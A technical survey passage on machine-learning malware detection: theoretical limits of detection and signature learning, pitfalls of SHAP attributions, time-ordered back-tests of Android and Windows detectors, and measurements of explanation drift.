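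The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" has two variables and so four combinations of truth values. The only one that satisfies it makes x₀ false and x₁ true, and the virus reaches it on the third test. A copy with the counter at 4 and the flag at "true" is therefore a descendant of the original. If the formula had no solution, no descendant could carry that flag, and a file that carried it would only look like a descendant. A detector that always tells descendants from such lookalikes would therefore also solve satisfiability. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations.

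Detection is much easier if the detector ignores the flag and reports any file with the right structure. This takes time proportional to the file's length, and the only errors are about impostors, which Spinellis expects users to tolerate. He was less sure about the future, because metamorphic viruses might change so much that scanners could search only for very short patterns, which also turn up in harmless data. His example is an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files, which probably contains any given four-byte pattern. If the data were random, each pattern would appear about four times.

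### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Cohen, Chess and White, and Spinellis all study perfect detection. A trained detector is expected to make some mistakes, so it is more useful to know how many an attacker can force while the detector is still learning. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) worked this out for automatic signature generators in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*.

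In their setting, a signature is a set of byte patterns that must all be present, such as "aaaa" and "bbbb". The learner receives one string at a time, predicts whether it is malicious, and then learns the right answer. The attacker surrounds each true pattern with decoys that look equally suspicious to the learner. If the signature has n patterns and each is one of r candidates, there are rⁿ possible signatures.

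Venkataraman and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes, where n is the number of patterns in the signature and r is the number of candidates for each. Suppose a string contains every candidate for all the patterns except one, and half the candidates for that one. The string is malicious only if the true pattern is in that half. Whatever the learner predicts, some signature consistent with everything so far makes the prediction wrong. Each mistake halves the list, so the attacker can force ten mistakes with a list of 1,024 candidates, and 40 with four patterns that each have such a list. A learner that makes random choices can still expect to make at least 20 mistakes, and the Winnow algorithm can keep its mistakes to about 48.

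A learner that may err in only one direction can be forced to make far more mistakes. In the same example, a learner that must never raise a false alarm can be made to miss n(r − 1) malicious strings, or 4,092. One that must never miss a malicious string can be made to raise rⁿ − 1 false alarms, or about 1.1 trillion. The second number is larger because the learner can infer from a malicious string that it contains every true pattern, but from a harmless string only that at least one is missing.

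These bounds assume that every label is correct and that the learner may use any kind of function, so neither better labelling nor a more sophisticated model would remove them. They also assume that the true signature never changes, which is why the learner eventually gets it right. Venkataraman and colleagues note that without this assumption it might never do so. The proof does not cover malware authors who replace the patterns, a situation that is worse for the learner.

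An attacker has less room to confuse the learner, however, when ordinary traffic rarely contains the true patterns together. If at most half of a signature's patterns appear together in normal traffic, the bound for one common class of learners falls from 40 mistakes to 10 in the example. So signature learning may still work for attacks that look very unlike normal traffic. The bounds also assume the worst case against a capable attacker, so they don't predict the everyday error rate.

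They do bear on explanations, though, because a learned signature, like a handwritten one, is its own explanation. While decoys are still on the list, the signature may include "cccc", which the attacker added as a decoy, and the explanation will then describe the signature accurately but the attack incorrectly.

### Two ways to hide a feature

Most detectors are too complicated to serve as their own explanations, so analysts use SHAP. Its credits depend on what stands in for the features not yet revealed, and there are two common rules:

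$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here S is the set of revealed features and S̄ the set of hidden ones. The conditional rule averages the detector's scores over files that share the revealed values. The interventional rule keeps the revealed values and fills in the rest from randomly chosen background files, even if the combination makes no sense. The rules agree if features vary independently, as they do for the toy detector with domain A and the background service. Features of real programs don't vary independently, since packing alone changes several at once.

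Mohseni and colleagues prove four lemmas about what goes wrong. One concerns the interventional rule and three concern the conditional rule.

Their lemma on the interventional rule shows that if groups of features depend on each other, the mixtures the rule creates don't follow the distribution of real files. For example, suppose half of all files are packed, with random-looking bytes and few strings, and the other half are unpacked, with less random bytes and many strings. If the bytes come from one file and the strings from another, half of the mixtures will be combinations that no file in the collection has. The detector wasn't trained on anything like them, but its scores on them still go into the explanation.

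Mohseni and colleagues measured how strongly real features depend on each other. In EMBER-2018, an earlier collection in the same series as EMBER2024, and in BODMAS, another collection of Windows programs, the byte counts, strings and measures of randomness varied together. In EMBER2024, pairs of structural groups, such as headers and imports, instead carried up to about 0.20 bits of information together that neither group carried alone. So the condition for the lemma holds in practice, but the lemma doesn't give the size of the resulting error, and the experiment didn't measure how much the credits changed.

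Researchers outside security disagree about which rule to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that hiding a feature should mean intervening on the detector's input. They therefore consider the interventional rule conceptually right and attempts to replace it with the conditional one flawed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". They cite an experiment in which other researchers built a model that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial mixtures, so its explanations looked fair.

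### Credit for features the detector never uses

The conditional rule avoids impossible mixtures, but it can give credit to a feature the detector ignores. Mohseni and colleagues first consider m features that all reveal the same hidden fact, such as whether the file is packed, when the detector uses only one of them. Whichever feature comes first in the order reveals the fact and gets all the credit. Each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/m of the total. If there are four such features, a file scores 0.9 and the average score is 0.5, each feature gets 0.1, instead of 0.4 for the one the detector uses and 0 for the other three.

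In this simple case, an analyst could recover the 0.4 by adding up the four credits, but Kumar and colleagues had already shown that this doesn't work in general. The earlier detector adds 4 points only when a file both contacts domain A and runs a background service. If knowing just one of these facts leaves the expected score near 0, each feature gets 2 points. Adding an exact copy of the service feature to the explanation raises domain A's credit to 2.67, because domain A gets the 4 points in every order where it comes after the service or its copy, which is four orders out of six. The service and its copy get 0.67 each, or 1.33 together, so domain A now looks twice as important as the service, although the detector treats them alike.

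Exact copies aren't necessary. Suppose a detector uses only feature B, and feature R merely tends to occur in files with a high B. With two features there are two orders. If B comes first, R adds nothing. If R comes first, it moves the expected score from the average of all files to the average of files that share its value. R's credit is half of that change:

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr),$$

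where g(B) is the detector's score. The sign of the credit thus depends entirely on whether files with that value of R score above or below average in the data at hand.

Let B be how random a file's bytes look, and let R be whether the file has a self-signed certificate, which this detector never checks. The detector's average score is 0.5, and the file in question scores 0.9. In an earlier collection, files with self-signed certificates are mostly packed malware and score 0.8 on average. Later, many harmless programs have these certificates too, and the average score of files with one falls to 0.2.

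| | Earlier data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score, files with the certificate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Credit for the certificate | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Credit for random-looking bytes | +0.25 | +0.55 |
| This file's score | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The file and the detector are the same in both columns. The population changed, and the analyst recalculated the averages from it. With the old data, the credits would have stayed at +0.15 and +0.25. An analyst who refreshes the data may therefore report explanation drift when neither the malware nor the detector has changed. The table could also lead an analyst to criticize the detector wrongly, first for relying on certificates as a sign of malware and later for relying on them as a sign of safety.

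The +0.15 still describes the data correctly, since files with the certificate did score higher. Kumar and colleagues describe a case where that information is useful. An auditor checking a lending model for discrimination may want to give credit to a variable that stands in for race, even if the model never reads race directly. But the number is misleading when someone takes it as evidence of what the detector uses.

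Under the interventional rule, an unused feature always gets zero credit. But the credits for features the detector does use depend on the background files, and even their signs can change. Suppose a linear detector gives a weight of +2 to the randomness of a file's bytes, and a file measures 6.5. The feature gets +1 against background files that average 6, but −1 against files that average 7. *Null importance* (2026) also points out that a feature with zero Shapley value may still contribute. If revealing a feature raises the score by 1 in one order and lowers it by 1 in the other, its credit is zero even though the detector uses it.

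### What the tree software calculates

For detectors built from decision trees, analysts usually use TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP. Sarpong and Commey describe two variants. One applies the interventional rule to a set of background files. The path-dependent variant uses the number of training files that went down each branch, and its results differ from the other variant's whenever features are correlated. Kumar and colleagues note that the path-dependent variant assigns zero attribution to features that appear in no tree, because the trees hold no information about them. The lemmas about unused features therefore don't describe this software exactly.

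The path-dependent variant has a different weakness. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that give the same output for every input but whose features this variant ranks differently. As a smaller example, suppose a detector outputs 1 if a file both contacts domain A and runs a background service, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training files contact the domain, half run the service, and 40% do both. One tree splits on the domain first and the other on the service first. For a file that does both, the path-dependent variant gives the domain 0.45 and the service 0.15 in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. Interventional SHAP gives each feature 0.3 in both trees.

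The difference can go beyond ranking. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two trees that make identical predictions, yet the same feature gets positive credit in one and negative credit in the other. Filom and colleagues also show that the path-dependent method estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional rule, even with very large data sets. Retraining a malware detector could therefore change an explanation while every verdict stays the same, only because the new trees test features in a different order.

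### The duplicate-feature experiment

Mohseni and colleagues tested the dilution lemma by adding copies of features to the EMBER-2018 malware data set and building tree detectors with LightGBM and XGBoost. According to the lemma, the original features should lose half of their credit when each has one copy.

The 49.5% loss came from LightGBM, where the total credit of the 20 original features fell from 4.08 to 2.061, while the copies received 2.262. With up to 100 added copies, the loss stayed at 40–50%, with a mean of 44.6%. The losses in XGBoost varied far more, with a mean of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80–90% of their credit, and others gained a little.

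Mohseni and colleagues never mention refitting, but they almost certainly trained a new detector on each enlarged table. One sign is the trees' choice between originals and copies. Another is that a detector trained on the original table has no input for an extra column. And if they used path-dependent TreeSHAP, the copies could have received credit only by appearing in the trees. Each new detector was as accurate as the original but had different trees.

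The 49.5% could therefore come from how the trees choose their splits and not from the conditional averages in the proof. If LightGBM chose more or less at random between two identical columns, about half of its splits would use the copies, and about half of the credit would go to them under either SHAP rule. The runs with more copies also point to the trees. The lemma predicts a loss of 91% with ten copies of each feature and 99% with a hundred, but the measured loss hardly changed. Mohseni and colleagues explain that the trees use few of the additional copies, which is plausible, but then the experiment supports the 1/m formula only for m = 2.

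The experiment still supports the weaker conclusion that two detectors with the same accuracy can give quite different explanations because one detector's feature table repeats information that the other's doesn't. Real tables of file features repeat a lot of information, so the credit given to a single feature is a poor guide to how much the detector depends on what that feature measures.

Mohseni and colleagues proved that credits can change sign and measured the dependence between features that makes this possible, but they didn't report a sign change in a working detector or show how often one happens. All four lemmas concern attribution, and the one about signs applies when the data change, whatever the cause. The lemmas don't show whether real malware changes in a way that moves the credits much. Other researchers have studied this by measuring the distance between one month's SHAP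 values and the next month's. Choosing between explanation methods also requires experimental criteria, because there is a proof against each rule.

Mohseni and colleagues didn't test files in date order on any of their three collections. BODMAS was built for studying how malware changes over time, so they could have trained a detector on its older files and then explained the detector's verdicts on the newer ones.

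## Back-tests of detectors on later malware

A back-test trains a detector on older files and tests it on newer ones. This imitates real use, because a detector can learn only from files that exist when someone trains it. Many published scores for malware detectors come from tests that shuffled files of all dates together, and those scores are much higher than back-test scores.

### Why shuffled files flatter a detector

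The usual shuffled test is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the files at random into ten equal parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This works well if the files are independent and future files resemble past ones. Malware meets neither condition, because it comes in families of similar files and new families keep appearing.

A shuffled test contains few unfamiliar families, apart from those with a single file. Suppose a collection contains three files from one family. When one is in the test part, each of the other two has about a nine in ten chance of being in the training data, so the detector was trained on at least one of them about 99% of the time. With five files, the figure is 99.99%.

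Shuffling also exposes the detector to later malware during training. The toy detector missed the variant that contacts domain B because no training file contacted that domain. After shuffling, the training data would include some of these variants, and the detector would learn to catch the rest.

### TESSERACT's three rules

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets out three rules for a realistic test. Earlier researchers had already proposed one of them, that every training file must be older than every test file. The other two were new and concern the period the files come from and their proportions.

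The malware and goodware in each test month must come from the same period, and the same should hold for the training data. Combining malware from one source with goodware from another breaks this rule if their dates differ. If all the malware predates a new Android function, for example, the detector can learn the shortcut that apps using the function are harmless, and so recognise an app's age rather than its behaviour.

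The test must also contain about the same share of malware as the detector would meet in use. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates for Android between 6% and 18.8% of apps, and settled on 10%. The share affects F1, which equals twice the number of malicious files caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of goodware. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it catches 80, misses 20 and raises 45 false alarms, so its F1 is 160/225, or 0.71. With 900 malicious apps, the same detector catches 720, misses 180 and raises 5 false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.89.

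These back-tests depend on correct dates. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date attached to each app's compiled code, and for 25,000 apps they checked that it matched the app's first appearance on VirusTotal. Dates in other collections are less consistent. Arp and colleagues gave August 2010 to October 2012 as the collection period for the Drebin apps, but when Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) looked up the same apps on VirusTotal for *Fast & Furious*, they found that 48 had first appeared there in 2009 and 37 in 2013 or 2014. A first appearance is also only the latest date on which a file could have been written, since malware can circulate for some time before anyone submits it.

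### One score for a whole back-test

A back-test produces a score for every month, which makes detectors hard to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced area under time, the area under the curve of monthly scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1+s_N}{2}+s_2+s_3+\dots+s_{N-1}\right).$$

Here N is the number of test months and sₖ is the score, usually F1, in month k. The first and last months count half as much as the others. If F1 is 0.9 in the first month, 0.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third, the bracket adds up to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and dividing by 2 gives an area under time of 0.7.

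A detector that scored 0.7 in all three months would also get 0.7, and so would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9. The single number is useful for choosing a detector that nobody will update for a fixed period, but less useful for deciding when to update one, because a steep fall and steady mediocre performance can produce the same number.

### Published detectors under the rules

Pendlebury and colleagues rebuilt or reran three published Android malware detectors: Drebin, MaMaDroid (which uses patterns in how functions call one another) and a neural network that reads Drebin's features. Their collection had 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They labeled an app as malware if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it and as goodware if none did, and they left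 out apps flagged by one to three.

The table gives F1 for two of the detectors. The malware share applies to both training and test files.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Date order, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Date order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row shows that date order alone isn't enough for a meaningful test. If 90% of the test files are malware, a program that flags every file has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are therefore about what that program would get.

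In the realistic test, most errors were missed malware. Over the two years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised 965 false alarms, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and raised 274. The neural network did best, with an area under time of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that the network's internal representation of the features might age more slowly, but they didn't claim that deep learning always lasts longer.

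Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in a longer version of *TESSERACT*. They dropped MaMaDroid because of its earlier results and again trained the detectors on apps from 2014. In shuffled tests, Drebin scored 0.85 and the neural network 0.84. In date order, both lost much of their accuracy by the third year.

| Area under time | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
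|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The network's advantage appeared in the second year and was gone by the third. The earlier ranking was correct for the two years tested, but two more years of apps overturned it, so comparisons between detectors can go out of date just as explanations can.

The two studies also found opposite effects from the mistake of taking malware and goodware from different periods. It raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the first study and lowered F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 in the second. A detector that has learned to tell periods apart can score higher or lower than it should, so researchers can't correct its score by subtracting a standard amount.

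In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a detector on a year of Android apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. In their main experiments, they instead updated the detector each month by adding newly labelled apps to the training data, then tested it on the next month's apps, as *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) describes.

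### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015, and 369,906 of them are malware. Its features are the same kinds of static text string that Drebin uses. Haque and colleagues trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test close to the training data. They also tested the detectors on two later periods. The results below are for LightGBM, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

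| Test files | F1 | Malware missed | Goodware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.49 | 1.74% | 2.69% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.48 | 50.51% | 1.85% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.24 | 64.10% | 1.30% |

As in the earlier studies, the detector failed by missing malware. Its false-alarm rate fell. The other three types of detector showed the same pattern and ended between 41.86 and 47.59.

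The starting score of 97.49 is somewhat too high because the test breaks the rule on dates by including apps from December 2013, which are older than the 2014 training apps. The feature list also appears to draw on the training portions of all years, including those after 2014. This could favour features that stayed common over time, which would make the later scores a little too high as well.

The class balance has a larger effect. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malware and goodware, contrary to TESSERACT's third rule, so that the detector would see a wide range of families and behaviours. If a tenth of the apps had been malware, the error rates in the table would give F1 scores of roughly 88, 60 and 49. The detector would still lose nearly half of its score, but it would start from a lower one.

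Haque and colleagues also couldn't keep the mix of malware and harmless apps equal. Malware made up 51% of the apps in 2013, 22% in 2017 and 1.6% in 2024. For 2025 they found only 23 malicious apps and 44,640 harmless ones. At the average false-alarm rate of 1.30%, a detector would wrongly flag about 580 of the harmless apps. Even if it caught all 23 malicious ones, its F1 would be about 7 out of 100.

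The reported score for 2018–2025 is an average over years, so 2025 counts as much as 2022, which has 41,648 malicious apps. If the score for 2025 was 7, the other seven years averaged about 53, compared with 47 for all eight. The sharp fall that Haque and colleagues report between 2023 and 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the malware share dropped from 15% to 1.6% at the same time.

The yearly scores also fell unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017 and recovering somewhat in 2019–2022. The later averages have standard deviations of 27 to 28 points, mostly because scores differ from year to year. So an analyst can't use the averages to estimate how much accuracy a detector loses per year.

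For comparison, Haque and colleagues ran the same detectors on API Graph, an older Android collection. LightGBM scored 85.95 a year after training, 66.77 the next year, and an average of 68.20 over the following four years. Haque and colleagues conclude that LAMDA contains stronger drift than API Graph. They are probably right, but the error rates on API Graph imply that about a tenth of its apps are malware, so the two sets of scores come from datasets with different proportions of malware.

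### Features from running the app and from its structure

Static strings are easy for a malware author to change, so one might expect other kinds of feature to last longer. *McNdroid* tested this on 858,859 Android apps, each described in three ways. The static features resemble Drebin's. The run-time features come from VirusTotal's sandbox reports, and the graph features summarise which functions in the app call which. All detectors trained on apps from 2013, and the list of static features came only from that year's training files, which avoids the possible leak in LAMDA. These are the F1 scores for LightGBM:

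| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Run-time | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Function-call graph | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

The run-time features did worse than the static ones in every period, probably because the run-time features the detectors relied on were mostly strings and file paths.

Combining the three kinds of feature raised F1 by 12 points in the last period. However, the researchers reported the best method of combining them for each detector and period. Nobody in 2013 could have known which method would work best a decade later, so part of this gain may come from choosing the method after seeing the results. In 2016–2017, even the best method scored slightly below static features alone.

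*McNdroid* kept only apps for which all three kinds of analysis succeeded, reducing the dataset from about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. The excluded apps, which the tools couldn't unpack or run properly, probably include some of the malware that tries hardest to avoid analysis, so the scores may be too high for all three kinds of feature.

### Windows detectors

Windows detectors have had fewer long back-tests. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) points out that EMBER-2018, one of the most widely used collections, wasn't built to study drift. The paper instead uses about 10,000 clean and 10,000 malicious files per day from the antivirus company Avast, covering the second half of 2019. This collection has nearly 3.7 million files with exact dates, but it is private. Haque and colleagues include even BODMAS, a public collection from 2021, among the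 Windows collections whose short time spans or different focus limit their use for studying long-term drift.

Kan and colleagues ran a back-test on about 255,000 harmless and 148,000 malicious EMBER files from 2017 and 2018. Decision trees trained on the first three months and tested on the next 21 had an area under time of 0.80. F1 dropped at the start of 2018 and settled at a lower level. EMBER's creators deliberately included more evasive malware in the 2018 files, so at least some of the drop comes from how they built the collection rather than from changes in malware.

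EMBER2024 is newer and much larger. Joyce and colleagues report that standard detectors resisted several weeks of drift on its Windows files, which they say challenges conventional wisdom about drift. The whole collection covers about 16 months, so it can't show how a detector performs after several years.

Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, ran a longer test of the same style of detector. He trained LightGBM on EMBER's features using files first seen before June 2022 and tested it on files from June 2023 to December 2024. The F1 scores for four groups of test files, in date order, were 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905. A loss of 4.3 points in about 18 months is small compared with the Android results, especially since the newest training file was a year old when the test began.

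### Why Android and Windows results differ

Kan and colleagues also found much less drift in Windows files than in Android apps. They argue that Windows malware evolves more steadily because Windows changes more slowly than Android. That is plausible, but the tests also differ in ways that would produce such a gap.

Features explain part of the difference. Drebin-style detectors use the exact names of domains, functions and app components, and Kan and colleagues counted more than two million of these in their apps. An old detector has no weight for a new name, and its feature table may not even have a column for it. EMBER's features instead describe properties such as byte frequencies and file headers, which every Windows program has regardless of its age. Moving a server to a new domain barely changes them. A small feature set doesn't guarantee durability, though, since *McNdroid*'s graph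 features took up only 2,793 columns and aged worse than its static ones.

The time span matters too. LAMDA's last test files are more than ten years newer than its training files, while the longest Windows test here reaches about two and a half years. But time can't account for the whole difference, because Drebin's score in the extended *TESSERACT* study fell to 0.51 in the second year, when Karbab's Windows detector was still above 0.9.

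The choice of malware probably explains much of the difference. Karbab's collection has 17 families and leaves out packed files. LAMDA has 1,380 families, plus 150,604 malicious files that share a family with no other file. In 2020, such files made up 30,644 of the 46,355 malicious apps. Karbab's test therefore consisted mostly of new versions of known families, while the Android tests also included malware with no known relatives.

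The labelling rule also makes some tests easier. The Android studies count an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flag it. For the EMBER files that Kan and colleagues used, the threshold was 40. Malware that 40 products recognise is probably well known or looks obviously malicious, so it should be easier to detect. A strict threshold gives more reliable labels, but it also removes many of the files on which an ageing detector would fail.

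A high share of malware in the test data also makes Windows detectors look better. About 41% of Karbab's files are malware, and his EMBER detector's overall precision of 92.8% and recall of 93.5% imply that it flagged about 5% of harmless files. With 10% malware, as in the *TESSERACT* tests, its F1 would be about 0.78 instead of 0.93. Nobody has a firm estimate of the right share for Windows, and it depends on where the detector runs, since an email gateway and a company laptop receive very different mixtures of files.

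After these adjustments, Windows detectors still seem to age more slowly than Android ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because no study here tested both platforms with the same labelling threshold, malware share and time span.

### A falling score doesn't give the reason

A back-test without retraining keeps the detector fixed, which rules out one of the four reasons for a changed explanation. But the files and the population both change, and the score doesn't separate their effects. F1 could fall by the same amount because known families changed their code, new families appeared, harmless apps began to resemble malware, or researchers found less malware to test on.

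LAMDA, by Haque and colleagues, suggests that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps behave more consistently over time than malware. But *McNdroid*, by a team that includes several of the same researchers, measured how far the features of each class had moved since 2013 and found that harmless apps had moved further than malware. The low false-alarm rate may instead mean that a detector treats anything unfamiliar as harmless, which would also explain why it misses so much new malware.

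F1 also doesn't record which features led to each verdict. A detector could keep its accuracy while relying on different features, or lose accuracy while the explanations for its remaining alarms stay the same. LAMDA and *McNdroid* both add SHAP measurements for this reason. The second case is a particular risk for analysts, who normally read explanations only for alarms. LAMDA's LightGBM detector raised no alarm for 64% of malicious apps from 2018–2025. The ones it still caught were probably those most like the malware of 2013 and 2014, so their explanations could look reassuringly familiar even though the detector missed most new malware.

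## Measurements of how explanations change over time

Researchers measure explanation drift by explaining a detector's verdicts on files from an earlier and a later period, then calculating how much the two lists of important features differ. Haque and colleagues describe the long-term reliability of explanations as underexplored, and only a few measurements exist for malware.

### Two distances between lists

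Jaccard distance compares two sets and ignores order. It equals one minus the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either set:

$$d_J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose a detector's four most important features last month were domain A, a background service, sending texts and reading contacts, and this month domain B has replaced domain A. The two sets share three of five distinct features, so the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1. The distance rises quickly because each replacement removes one shared feature and adds one to the total. Two lists of 100 features are 0.18 apart if they share 90 and 0.67 apart if they share 50.

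Kendall distance is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Four features make six pairs, so swapping the top two gives a distance of 1/6, or 0.17, while the Jaccard distance stays at 0. A completely reversed ranking gives 1, and two unrelated rankings give about 0.5. The definition assumes that both rankings contain the same features, so the researcher has to decide how to handle a feature that appears in only one.

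### LAMDA's monthly lists

Haque and colleagues calculated both distances for the Android apps in LAMDA, from June 2013 to January 2025. For each month they explained a neural network's verdicts on 100 apps with SHAP, using another 100 as background, and compared the 100 most important features with the previous month's. The Jaccard distance stayed near 0.9 almost throughout. If two such lists share k features, then

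$$\frac{k}{200-k}=0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{20}{1.1}\approx 18.$$

About 18 of the top 100 features in a typical month were still in the top 100 a month later. Two random lists of 100 from LAMDA's 4,561 features would share about two, so the lists are not arbitrary. But if the turnover is real, an analyst who learned in May which features mattered would be wrong about most of them by June. The distance between consecutive months' lists dropped sharply only once, around September 2017, which the researchers say might be a rare stable period or an anomaly.

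The Kendall distances are harder to use. Haque and colleagues call them moderate and steady, and conclude that the order of the features fluctuates too. They don't explain how they ranked features that appear in only one list, and 18 shared features give 153 pairs to compare, while a full list of 100 gives 4,950. They also write that high Jaccard or low Kendall values indicate drift, but a low Kendall distance means that the rankings are similar. Low values would indicate drift if they were using Kendall's correlation, which falls as rankings diverge.

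On API Graph, the older Android collection, both distances were lower and gradually fell between 2013 and 2018. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the top 1,000 features, LAMDA's Jaccard distances were moderate to high, with spikes in early 2017, 2018 and 2024. API Graph's were mostly below 0.3, so most pairs of consecutive lists shared at least 824 features. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger drift in LAMDA.

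### How much of the distance is drift

The files and the population changed from month to month, but it is unclear whether the detector did. Haque and colleagues copied their network's design from Chen, Ding and Wagner, who updated their detector every month, but Haque and colleagues don't say whether they updated theirs. They list retraining among the possible causes of explanation drift. The dates don't settle the question, because the series starts in June 2013, while the detectors in LAMDA's accuracy tests were trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. Either this network had a shorter training period or the first months of the series include its training data.

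The explanation method is a bigger worry. The researchers used KernelExplainer, SHAP software that samples groups of features at random. With 4,561 features, the number of possible groups has more than 1,300 digits, so the sample covers almost none of them. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) repeats another team's caution that KernelExplainer's sampling may have added to the SHAP instability that team measured.

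Sampling 200 apps a month adds more noise, because KernelExplainer gives a string no credit if none of those apps contains it. A string found in one app in 200 has a 63% chance of appearing in a month's sample. Even if its popularity never changes, it is more likely to appear in only one of two consecutive months (46%) than in both (40%). LAMDA keeps even rarer strings, down to one app in a thousand. Common strings, such as requests for internet access, would appear every month, so sampling can't explain the whole distance. Sampling noise matters most near the bottom of a top-100 list, where credits are small and close together.

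The mix of malware and goodware may also have varied, but the researchers don't report it. Malware was so rare among LAMDA's 2024 apps that, if they picked the 100 apps at random, each sample from that year contained one or two malicious apps. The list for those months would then mostly explain why harmless apps looked harmless. The sharp drop in malware between 2023 and 2024 could explain the early 2024 spike in the top-1,000 distances, but so could a real change in the apps.

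To separate noise from drift, a researcher could split a single month's apps into two halves, explain each half separately, and measure the distance between the resulting lists. If that distance were also 0.9, the monthly figures would contain no detectable drift. If it were 0.5, the halves would share 67 features, and the passing of a month would reduce that number by 49. Haque and colleagues ran each month's analysis five times to stabilise the results, but they don't say what differed between the runs or how far apart the five lists were. A second test would compare June 2013 with progressively later months. Drift should increase the distance as the gap grows, while pure noise would leave it unchanged. The data and code are public, so anyone can run both tests.

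The contrast with API Graph doesn't make up for the missing test, because the size of the feature table affects the distance. Haque and colleagues don't give the number of features for API Graph. If it had 1,200, two lists of 1,000 would have to share at least 800, and their distance could not exceed 0.33. Two random lists of 1,000 from LAMDA's 4,561 features would share about 219, for a distance of 0.88. A low distance on API Graph may therefore be due as much to the size of its table as to the apps.

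For an analyst, a list of the top 100 features estimated from 100 apps is unreliable a month later, whatever the cause. How fast the reasons for the detector's decisions change is still unknown.

### Groups of features over a decade

*McNdroid* has a steadier measurement, because it adds up SHAP credits by group of features. The detectors learned only from 2013 apps and never changed, which rules out retraining as a cause. For each group, the researchers calculated its share of the total credit, ignoring plus and minus signs, for apps from 2014, from 2016–2017 and from 2018–2025. These are the shares for the features that summarise which functions call which:

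| Feature group | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TelephonyManager (details of the phone and its network) | 14.3% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| WebView (showing web pages inside an app) | 7.8% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Activity functions (an app's screens) | 6.2% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| View functions (items on a screen) | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| Graph statistics (the shape of the call graph) | 5.4% | 7.9% | 15.5% |

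Credit moved from calls to particular Android functions towards the overall structure of the app, although the View functions also gained. The shift is much larger than the noise, since the reported spread of each share is below 0.3 points. TelephonyManager's share fell to 4.8%. It would have fallen only to about 12.8% if just the credit for graph statistics had grown, so the shift isn't a side effect of using percentages.

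SHAP credits a feature for how far its value moves the score away from the background, so call-graph features can gain credit in a fixed 2013 detector simply because apps' call graphs have changed. *McNdroid* supports this reading, as the call-graph features drifted further from their 2013 values than the static or run-time features did. But the paper doesn't name the classifier it explained or the background files, and SHAP credits depend on both. The later credits also come from detectors that performed poorly. With call-graph features alone, none of the six types of detector scored above 30 out of 100 on F1 on apps from 2018–2025.

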